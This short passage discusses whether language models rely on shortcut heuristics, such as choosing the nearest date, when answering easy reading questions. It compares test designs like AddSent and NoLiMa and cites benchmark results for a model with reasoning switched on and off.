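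The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what models can do and the second about what tests require. The evidence supports both claims, but what models do on complete, easy items is much less certain. A good test would leave the text complete and make the shortcut point to a wrong answer, as AddSent did, then compare current models with reasoning on and off. NoLiMa makes the proximity heuristic useless by removing the words that the question and text share, rather than by placing a wrong answer near those words.

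Success on hard new problems does not show that a model avoids shortcuts on easy ones. According to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 90.1% on a set of difficult science questions. With its reasoning switched off, the same model kept about half of its above-chance performance on MNLI after the nouns were removed. An easy question about a short passage often has a shortcut that works, which a hard problem may not. A model that can follow a long argument can still answer the easy question by picking the nearest date, and its answer will usually be correct.
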